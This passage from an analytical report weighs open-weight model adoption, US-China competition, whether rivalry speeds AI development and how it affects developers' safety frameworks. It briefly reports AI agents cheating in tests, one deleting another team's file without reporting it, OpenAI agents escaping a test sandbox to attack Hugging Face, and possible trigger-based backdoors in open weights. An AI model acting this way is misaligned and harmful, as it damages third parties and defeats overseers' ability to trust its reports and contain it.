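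Most downloads are also of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is partly because developers release far more small models. When Hugging Face (2026) compared typical leading models of each size, those with one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as those with more than 100 billion.

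Downloads are therefore a poor guide to how much flagship models are used. Alibaba's Qwen had about 55 times as many downloads as Moonshot's models in those seven months, although Moonshot makes the best open-weight model. The likes that Hugging Face users give to models they admire tend to go to famous releases instead. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

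### How large the Chinese lead is

Hugging Face's August 2026 report counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen from January to July, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion for Qwen. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* describes that figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, whereas Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says Qwen reached it in six months. Alibaba's figure isn't comparable with Google's 418 million, which covers only downloads from Hugging Face.

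Qwen is so dominant that the national comparison depends heavily on it. The table uses Lambert and Brand's data, and its second and third rows subtract each country's largest model family.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked downloads to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | China 1.6 to 1 |
| Without Qwen | 208 million | 723 million | US 3.5 to 1 |
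| Without Qwen and Meta's Llama | 208 million | 247 million | US 1.2 to 1 |
| Ten most downloaded models with 100–250 billion parameters, May 2026 | 19.5 million | 37.8 million | US 1.9 to 1 |
| Ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, May 2026 | 94.7 million | 24.5 million | China 3.9 to 1 |
| New derivative models, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | China 2.7 to 1 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accounts for the entire American figure in the 100–250 billion parameter class. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. American developers can evidently still attract users when they release a good model in a size that people want.

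Derivative models are better evidence than downloads that people are working with a model, because someone has to adapt the model to make each one. Constellation Research quotes the August report's counts of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen led Google by 1.8 to 1 in derivatives but by 4.9 to 1 in downloads. By late November Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

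The number of derivatives depends heavily on how they are defined, however. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model that uploaders had tagged with Qwen's name. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a laptop. No count includes the adapted models that companies keep private, which may be the most valuable ones.

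### Tokens, requests and bills

Cumulative downloads can never fall, so a decline in a model's use shows up in token counts but not in download totals. Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and practically none by that August, yet its Llama models remained second in total downloads. Token shares can also rise quickly, as when a model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of open-weight tokens by January.

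The Chinese share of tokens depends on which models are in the total. Lambert and Brand put it at 72.7% in January 2026 among the ten most used open-weight models. When closed models are included, the share is about half, with Chinese models handling 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens that went through OpenRouter from August 3 to 9, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*. Usage can also be measured in requests instead of tokens. Open-weight models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

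Open-weight models' share is smallest when measured by spending. In late November they processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for about a quarter of the spending, which implies that their tokens cost about a tenth as much as closed models'. Their share of spending is even smaller among businesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 95% of API spending in Menlo's September survey, and Anthropic and OpenAI alone received 95.6% in Ramp's October token data.

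These figures are compatible with a lot of open-weight use. Suppose a group of companies spends $95 on closed models and $5 on open-weight ones that cost a tenth as much per token. The $5 buys as many tokens as $50 would at the closed price, so open-weight models process about a third of the tokens (50 ÷ 145). Their share is higher if some of the companies also run open-weight models on their own machines, because those costs appear as spending on chips and electricity.

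Ramp measures adoption more directly, by the share of AI-buying firms that pay for model-serving platforms, which run open-weight models for customers. That share rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). The measure misses firms that use the same models through a large cloud company or on their own servers.

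In a letter his office published, Senator Tom Cotton cites a much higher estimate, that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* gives 80% as the share using Chinese models among developers who build with open models, a much narrower group. If 30% of start-ups used open models and 80% of those chose Chinese ones, 24% of all start-ups would be using Chinese models.

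### Why companies give models away

A developer that spends millions of dollars on a model and lets anyone download it needs another way to benefit from it. Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud service to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, Rai reports. Because Qwen comes in many sizes, a programmer can start with a small model on a laptop and later rent a large one from Alibaba without switching to another model family. Alibaba has also invested in chips for running open models in Chinese data centres, according to Hugging Face. But it keeps some of its stronger models behind an API, so the free models partly advertise the paid ones.

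Open weights also help a Chinese company reach foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a server in China. But those customers pay whoever runs the model rather than its developer. Nolan reports that in August Moonshot was in early talks to get up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3.

Nvidia has a simpler reason to give models away: it profits when more people run AI on its chips. Axios describes Nvidia's Nemotron models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for the company's chips and software. Even a small rise in revenue could exceed the cost of pretraining such a model. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96 billion by August, so a 0.1% rise would bring in $96 million in a quarter. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger run than Nemotron 3 Ultra's, would have cost roughly $22 million. Nolan's newsletter lists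 reports that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. If the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the main source of download figures while its own models compete for downloads.

Amazon probably has a similar motive to Alibaba's, since it can rent out the computers that run its Ergo model. OpenAI has more to lose, because a free model could take customers from its own API. The gpt-oss models it released in August 2025 gave developers an alternative to Qwen, but were well behind its flagship, which limited that risk.

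Meta went furthest in releasing open weights but has since become more restrictive. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama would not cut into Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta's flagship Muse models are closed, though it has released a smaller one, Muse-Glimmer-30B, under a permissive licence. People had downloaded it 1.25 million times by the end of November. Meta still earns its money from advertising, so its business model alone can't explain why it was once so open.

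Recruiting is another possible motive for releasing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing research and weights makes a company more attractive to engineers. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the appeal of working on a successful model.

Some American officials see a national strategy behind the Chinese releases. According to longform.social's summary, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress, argues that permissive licences and low prices spread Chinese models abroad and undercut American rivals. It also describes a second loop, in which Beijing pushes factories and logistics companies to use AI and the resulting data help developers improve their models. This loop depends mainly on use inside China, because a company abroad that runs Qwen on its own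 servers doesn't send Alibaba any data.

State policy may well encourage open release, but that doesn't mean Chinese developers are selling below cost to damage their rivals. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek kept 82.9% of its API revenue after paying the direct costs of serving customers, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarises. This gross margin excludes other costs, such as research, and after those the company lost 715 million yuan overall on revenue of 475 million yuan (about $71 million).

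### What closed developers have lost

The price pressure seems strongest on cheaper models. OpenAI's 80% cut in July applied to Luna, one of its cheaper models, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices are only 20% below its predecessor's. This pattern would fit open-weight models competing mainly for routine work, but lower costs of running small models could also explain it.

List prices also exaggerate what a customer saves by switching. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much per output token as Anthropic's Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at $3.99 per task and Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41, 凤凰网科技 reports. The saving is still large, but Fable 5 cost only about 3.4 times as much per task. Over a thousand tasks, Fable 5 would cost $9,420 more and solve about ten more, or about $942 for each extra task solved.

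Some companies have moved work away from closed models. The information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen and moved document-review tasks to it from Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built its new model on Kimi K3 after years of customising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By Harvey's own assessment, the new model beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at complex legal work. Neither case shows how much spending left the closed developers.

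Closed-model developers still appear to have lost little business to open models overall. Kharazian found in August that the growth of open models had not reduced businesses' spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, and that new buyers were still choosing those two companies. OpenAI's business sales then doubled in the third quarter.

Among the companies Ramp tracks, 4.4% of token spending goes to developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI. If all of it went to those two, their sales to these companies would rise by about 5%, which is a rough upper limit on the sales they lose there to open-weight models. On OpenRouter, where buyers care more about price, the same calculation gives closed developers an increase of roughly a third. Both limits assume that customers' total spending would stay the same. The OpenRouter figure would be far larger if customers bought the same number of tokens at closed-model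 prices, but many would use less AI.

Payment data can't capture every effect of open-weight releases. A customer may use the threat of switching to Kimi to negotiate a discount on Claude, and a developer may decide against a price rise without announcing it. In June, analysts at the bank UBS found that about 60% of firms had limited their AI spending, often by sending simple tasks to cheaper models. Those models may be open-weight or closed, so the finding alone doesn't show that open-weight developers are winning that business.

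Token spending was nearly flat in October, which could be an early sign of lost sales. But the share going to the most expensive closed models rose that month, so any sales lost to open-weight models were probably of cheaper closed models.

### Whether American companies should use Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China, began investigating companies' use of Chinese models in April 2026. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive had said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In July they also wrote to DoorDash. They accepted that the models had commercial appeal, including lower costs and greater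 customisation, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

In a report published on November 20, the House chairmen call the spread of Chinese models through American companies a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

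Chinese law obliges companies to give the security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request, according to a letter to Airbnb published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). This is a strong argument against sending sensitive data to a service in China, but a weaker one against running downloaded weights on American servers, because the developer never receives the data. The authorities could still ask a developer to build in a hidden flaw before release.

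Cotton makes this second argument in the same letter, in which he asks for a ban covering government agencies and contractors. "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models, and auditing produces limited assurances," he writes, as quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A backdoor would be behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. The chairmen cite research by the security company CrowdStrike that links flaws in code written by DeepSeek to politically sensitive prompts. This tendency would remain in the weights wherever they ran, though it could be an accident of training.

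Open weights protect against this less than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. An auditor can test the weights but can't check what data they were trained on. Closed models are no easier to inspect, so the case for treating Chinese models differently depends on how much a buyer trusts the developer and its government.

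Security analysts also object to Chinese open models' effect on the industry. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers rely on smuggled chips and on distilling American models, and that their success is displacing American developers of open models. A ban would remove some of that competition, but it could also push customers towards closed models unless American developers offered comparable open ones. Ergo still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, but gpt-oss-120b's popularity suggests that many users don't need the best model.

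Defenders of open release argue that it serves people whom closed developers don't. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and a program that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Hugging Face says governments can adapt open-weight models to local data and laws and run them on domestic hardware. Researchers also depend on open-weight models. 凤凰网科技 reports that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed models three to one.

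These are good arguments against restricting open-weight models in general, but they don't fully address the position of the chairmen, who want more American open models and restrictions on Chinese ones in sensitive settings. A broader ban was also under discussion in Washington over the summer. Silicon Valley largely opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), and Mozilla reported in September that Washington had decided against one.

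Even a narrow rule would need to define a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen, and Harvey built on Kimi K3, so a contractor could depend on Chinese weights without downloading them. A rule that covered only original releases would miss most of this use. If it also covered derivatives, contractors would have to find out which models every AI product they bought was built on, and suppliers may not have published that information.

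## Judging whether competition speeds up development

Competition probably gets finished models to customers sooner. There is much less evidence that it makes the best models improve faster, and some of its effects, such as secrecy, slow progress down.

The claim that competition speeds up development compares the real world with one nobody can observe, in which the leading developers have fewer rivals, or rivals that are further behind, and a given capability arrives later. Competition may affect releases, investment and underlying progress differently. Releases speed up when developers put models on sale earlier or more often, investment when they add chips and researchers faster, and underlying progress when the best model that anyone can build improves faster. For example, a company that responds to a rival by releasing a finished model a month early changes its release date without making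 any model better.

### How rivals could hurry one another

A developer with no close rival can delay releasing a finished model to test it further or to get enough chips to serve it. Once a rival offers a model that is as good, the developer loses customers by waiting. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the analyst Kim Isenberg predicted that it would "trigger some code red for some", according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*.

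Rivalry can lead a developer to release a finished model sooner, but only by as long as the developer would otherwise have held it. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after it finished training the model, but released GPT-6 Astra fewer than 126 days after finishing it. If rivalry explains the whole difference, customers got Astra at least three months sooner. That gain happens only once, because if OpenAI releases every later model three months early too, its models will still improve at the same yearly rate.

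Competition could have a more lasting effect through investment. A company that expects its rivals to double their computing capacity may double its own, and larger orders encourage chip makers to build more factories. But developers would also order more chips if they had more customers. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, but its revenue has grown faster too, so the growth in spending could reflect either competition or customer demand.

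The argument from competition with China is about policy as much as business. Axios describes a dilemma for the American government, in which tougher safety rules "could slow U.S. labs just as China accelerates". The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and both countries progress at the same rate. If American progress fell to half speed, China would catch up in a year. If Chinese progress also fell, to three-quarters speed, catching up would take two years.

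If American developers slowed down, Chinese progress might well slow too, because followers copy the leaders' published methods and perhaps distil their models. The more Chinese developers depend on copying, the less an American slowdown would help them overtake. But a government that believes a slowdown would let China overtake has a reason to avoid rules that would slow its developers, so the belief can speed up development even if it is wrong.

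### How rivalry could slow progress

When chips are scarce, companies bidding against one another partly just raise the price. Google pays SpaceX about three times as much per H100-equivalent as long-term rentals cost in August 2025. Higher prices may eventually lead to more factories, but they don't add chips this year.

Rivals also repeat one another's work. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Suppose five equal developers each spend half their research compute on experiments that the other four also run. A single company with all their chips would need to run each experiment only once, which would free 40% of their combined research compute (four-fifths of a half). But it might miss good ideas, since five independent teams are more likely to try something that a single management team would reject.

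Secrecy makes this duplication worse, and companies are open about why they keep secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published measurements of the company's training progress but conceded that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, replied with Anthropic's own data and remarked that developers rarely share such figures.

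Anthropic was more guarded with METR, which had privileged access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

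Much progress still happens in public. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Anyone could use these improvements, so they don't depend on one closed developer racing another. But the test runs were about a millionth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, and methods that help small models may not help large ones as much.

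Price competition can also cut the money available for research. Axios argues that Kimi K3 threatens American developers' pricing power and the case for building ever-larger data centres. The effect on research funding is probably small so far, because closed developers have lost little business to open-weight models and investors fund much of OpenAI's spending.

### Do flagships follow rivals' flagships?

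If developers rush out models in response to one another, their release dates should cluster. Epoch AI lists the dates and index scores of the main models up to August 13, 2026. The table below counts a release if it beat the developer's own previous best, leaving out "Pro" versions, which use more computing per answer. For releases from September on, the table uses Artificial Analysis scores.

| Developer | New bests in 2025 | Average interval | New bests in 2026, to November 18 | Average interval |
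|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 120 days | 6 | 57 days |
| Anthropic | 5 | 80 days | 7 | 50 days |
| Google | 4 | 86 days | 5 | 73 days |

All three developers released new flagships more often in 2026, and OpenAI did so about twice as often. Six pairs of releases by different developers came within a week of each other:

| Dates | Releases |
|---|---|
| August 5 and 7, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
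| November 18 and 24, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex |
| April 16 and 23, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| September 1 and 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| November 17 and 18, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

Chance would produce about as many close pairs, so this is not strong evidence that companies are responding to one another. Excluding Claude Opus 5.5, which came out sometime between September 9 and October 27, there are 29 releases, which form 279 pairs from different developers. Two random dates in a period of 687 days have about a 15 in 687 chance of falling within a week of each other, so the expected number of close pairs is 6.1 (279 × 15 ÷ 687).

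In four of the pairs, the releases came within two days of each other. Random dates would produce about two such pairs on average, and four or more about one time in seven. The chance of four or more is higher still if we account for companies rarely releasing models at weekends. Some of the timing may be deliberate, but this is weak evidence for it.

Even if rival releases were clearly bunched together, that would show only that companies time their announcements, since the second company in each pair must already have had its model ready. The lack of bunching doesn't show that rivalry has no effect, because companies that are always in a hurry would release models early all year, not just around a rival's release.

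Google's apparent pace of development depends heavily on the period chosen. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, and Neon followed on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). That made four models in 49 days, or in 36 days if we count from October 13, when Google opened Argon to everyone. But from February 19 to August 13, Google went 175 days without a new best model, even as OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead. Pressure from rivals was evidently not enough to produce a better model that spring.

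### Did the models improve faster?

More frequent releases can mean smaller improvements in each one. In 2025 each new OpenAI flagship gained about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. The four released between February and July 2026 gained about 1.9 points each. OpenAI released flagships more than twice as often, but its yearly rate of improvement rose by only about a quarter, from 10.8 points to 13.5. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so that increase may not be real.

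The period after GPT-4's release in March 2023 comes closest to showing what happens when the leading developer has no close rival. Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, scored nearly seven points lower. No model in Epoch AI's data beat GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly did in February 2024, 352 days after GPT-4's release. OpenAI then released two better models within 74 days, which suggests that a close rival affects release dates, but together those models raised the top score by only about two points.

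The best models started to improve faster in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Since then the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Another Epoch AI analysis found a similar acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. The introduction of reasoning models fits the timing better than any change in the number of rivals does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google split the 10 records for non-reasoning models almost equally, but OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records in the faster period.

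Rivalry may still help a new method to spread. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster in 2024, when OpenAI's did, but had a similar acceleration in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects the later acceleration came from the same method reaching Anthropic. Epoch AI's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. However, almost a third of the later gain came from one model, Fable 5.

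### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining shows signs of a more recent acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better.

Pachocki published this measure for 13 OpenAI models, tested on unseen code from OpenAI's own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, a year's progress typically raises the probability that a model gives to the right token by 17% (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17), compared with 2% at the old rate.

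The data cover only one developer, one kind of text and a few months since the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which can affect the scores.

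Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Sevenfold faster improvement in loss therefore doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in what models can do.

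Slow progress before 2026 is some evidence against the view that competition speeds up development. OpenAI faced strong rivals from 2024 on, yet Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an ordinary explanation for the sudden change: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few larger runs. If so, the improvement is mostly catching up and should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Competition may have made OpenAI keener to fix its pretraining, but there is no way to tell from the loss figures.

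### AI in the developers' own research

Another possible cause of the change is that AI now does part of the research. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work at the prices customers would pay for it. Doubling every month for a year would be a 4,000-fold increase, so this pace can't last long. The measure also tracks how much AI the researchers use, which is weak evidence of how much they discover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks outputs separately, including code, experiments and model capability, and describes the agents' performance as uneven.

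Estimates of how much AI increases researchers' productivity have risen during the year. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. In July, Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI led Thomas Kwa to argue in METR's *Notes* (2026) that individual researchers were more than twice as productive.

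Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it takes half of a researcher's time and agents make that half eight times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8)). Experiments still have to wait for chips. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose at roughly the same rate until June 2026, so any large speed-up from agents had not yet appeared in released models. It may appear later, since research takes months to reach customers.

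### How a small lead could grow

If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best model may improve fastest and pull further ahead. Suppose two developers both gain 14 points a year and the leader is three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. The leader then builds a research agent that raises its pace to 21 points a year, and the follower builds an equally good one three months later. By then the leader has gained another 5.25 points and the follower 3.5, so the lead has grown from 3.5 to 5.25 points.

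At the new pace, the wider gap of 5.25 points is still three months of progress. If each new agent speeds up work on the next, a three-month lead could become a very large difference in capability. The lead in time grows only if the follower can't repeat the leader's steps at the same pace, for example because it has fewer chips.

Several things could stop the lead from growing. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that standard models of research leave out the difficulty of dividing work among many researchers and combining the results. A thousand copies of an AI researcher may all have to wait for the same experiment. This difficulty could delay or prevent runaway acceleration.

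Followers can also obtain the leader's discoveries. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines what would happen if developers agreed to stop at a certain level of loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods that their companies couldn't yet use, and rivals could steal these methods or learn of them through leaks. Theft and leaks can also occur without any agreement, when a leader keeps its best methods to itself. A leader that sells its best coding agent lets rivals use it, subject to the leader's terms, which is one reason to keep that agent in-house.

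### Separating rivalry from other causes

The best tests are events that weaken one company for reasons unrelated to its rivals' plans. One occurred in June 2026, when a government order took Fable 5 offline until July 1. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol eight days after Fable returned and 77 days after GPT-5.5. The 77-day interval was OpenAI's longest of the year, as we would expect if it had felt less pressure, but the interval before GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly as long, at 75 days. The outage was also short, so it would have had little effect on training. Announced pauses could provide further tests if we can compare what rivals did with their plans from before the announcement.

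Internal records would be more informative than public dates. For each model, an outside reviewer would need the date training finished, the release date planned at that time, and the actual release date. If developers regularly released models earlier than planned after a rival's launch, and rarely did so otherwise, rivalry would be the likely cause. For investment, the reviewer could check whether chip orders rose after a rival announced a new data centre or after the company's own forecast of demand went up.

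Underlying progress is the hardest to test, because a reviewer would have to show that competition made research happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Comparable loss curves from several developers would help. If they showed progress speeding up everywhere at about the same time, a shared cause such as better coding agents or newer chips would be more likely. If each developer sped up soon after a rival pulled ahead, the case for competition would be stronger, although copying the rival's methods could produce the same pattern.

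## Judging what competition does to safety rules and testing

Competition has probably weakened the safety rules that developers set for themselves. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped a promise to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have loosened similar promises. There is much less evidence that competition has made the models less safe. The newest flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies competing hardest for American businesses, cheat less in independent tests than Google's and SpaceXAI's.

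### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster.

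A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower then compares two payoffs:

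- If it overtakes, it can expect just under s − D.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e).

Overtaking brings no gain as long as s − D is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so, as in the paper's formula, it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is higher.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would overtake, because its expected payoff would be nearly 0.3 from overtaking and only 0.25 from waiting.

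More teams and more information can both increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chances fall to 50% and 80%. Public benchmarks could therefore add to the danger by showing developers how close their rivals are, but outsiders need them to find out what a model can do.

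These teams compete in a race that ends with one winner, whereas among real companies' products, eleven AI models led the Artificial Analysis index in eleven months of 2026. A company that loses first place for a month loses some sales, which is a much weaker reason to gamble than losing everything. The reason would become stronger if developers believed one of them was about to pull permanently ahead.

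In the model, safety work always slows development, but in practice some of it also improves the product. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the real market, the second and third companies release their AI systems too, so the total risk may be higher than an estimate based only on the leader's precautions.

The model predicts that developers will take fewer precautions when the race is close and when losing would be worse for them. Its percentages aren't estimates of real risk, because nobody can convert a three-point lead on a benchmark index into a value of D.

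### Why carelessness can be expensive

An unsafe product can lose customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A company whose agent did this might well switch to another developer. If the damage were serious, a court might order compensation, and an insurer might raise its price or refuse cover.

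A careful company with a leading model can also influence its rivals. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that its approach draws on the same idea, which it credits to METR. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but a company could use the same argument to justify almost any release.

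The main objection is that buyers can't see most of the risk. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A company that tries the agent on 500 tasks will notice its price and speed on the first day, but has a 95% chance of seeing no serious harm (0.9999⁵⁰⁰).

Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Courts can make a company compensate outsiders, but an engineered pandemic would cost far more than any developer could pay.

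Safety precautions may even put customers off. Kharazian blamed Fable 5's slow start partly on its strict data-storage terms. Anthropic had earlier completed an internal report on how changing its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. If Fable's terms resulted from that work, some customers were avoiding a safety measure.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together. It helps if each developer trusts the others to cooperate ("high trust"), gains a lot if everyone is careful ("shared upside") and loses a lot if nobody is ("shared downside"). It also helps if each developer loses little by being careful alone ("low exposure") and gains little by being careless alone ("low advantage").

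A simple example shows how these conditions work together. The numbers are one developer's payoffs:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer hurries | 12 | 4 |

The payoff from hurrying is two points higher whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival doesn't help. Now suppose that lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff from hurrying alone from 12 to 8. Being careful becomes the better choice if the developer thinks there is more than a 50% chance that its rival will be careful. If the payoff from being careful alone also rises from 2 to 3, a chance above one in three is enough. Customers and courts therefore don't have to catch every careless act, as long as they take away most of the advantage of hurrying.

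### What developers allow themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, use or release. The frameworks differ on what a company may do if a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. The table's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI rely on *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks.

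| Developer | If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may lower its own requirements, under four conditions |
| Anthropic | It keeps to its own plans, but commits to its stricter industry-wide standards only if it is confident that rivals are following them |
| Google DeepMind | It has weakened or dropped its pledge to pause on its own |
| Meta | It has weakened or dropped its pledge to pause on its own |
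| SpaceXAI | Its danger thresholds don't control releases, so it hardly needs an exception |

The institute says that some of the companies that weakened their pledges made those pledges depend on competitors' conduct, but it doesn't name the companies in its key findings.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Before lowering its requirements, it has to:

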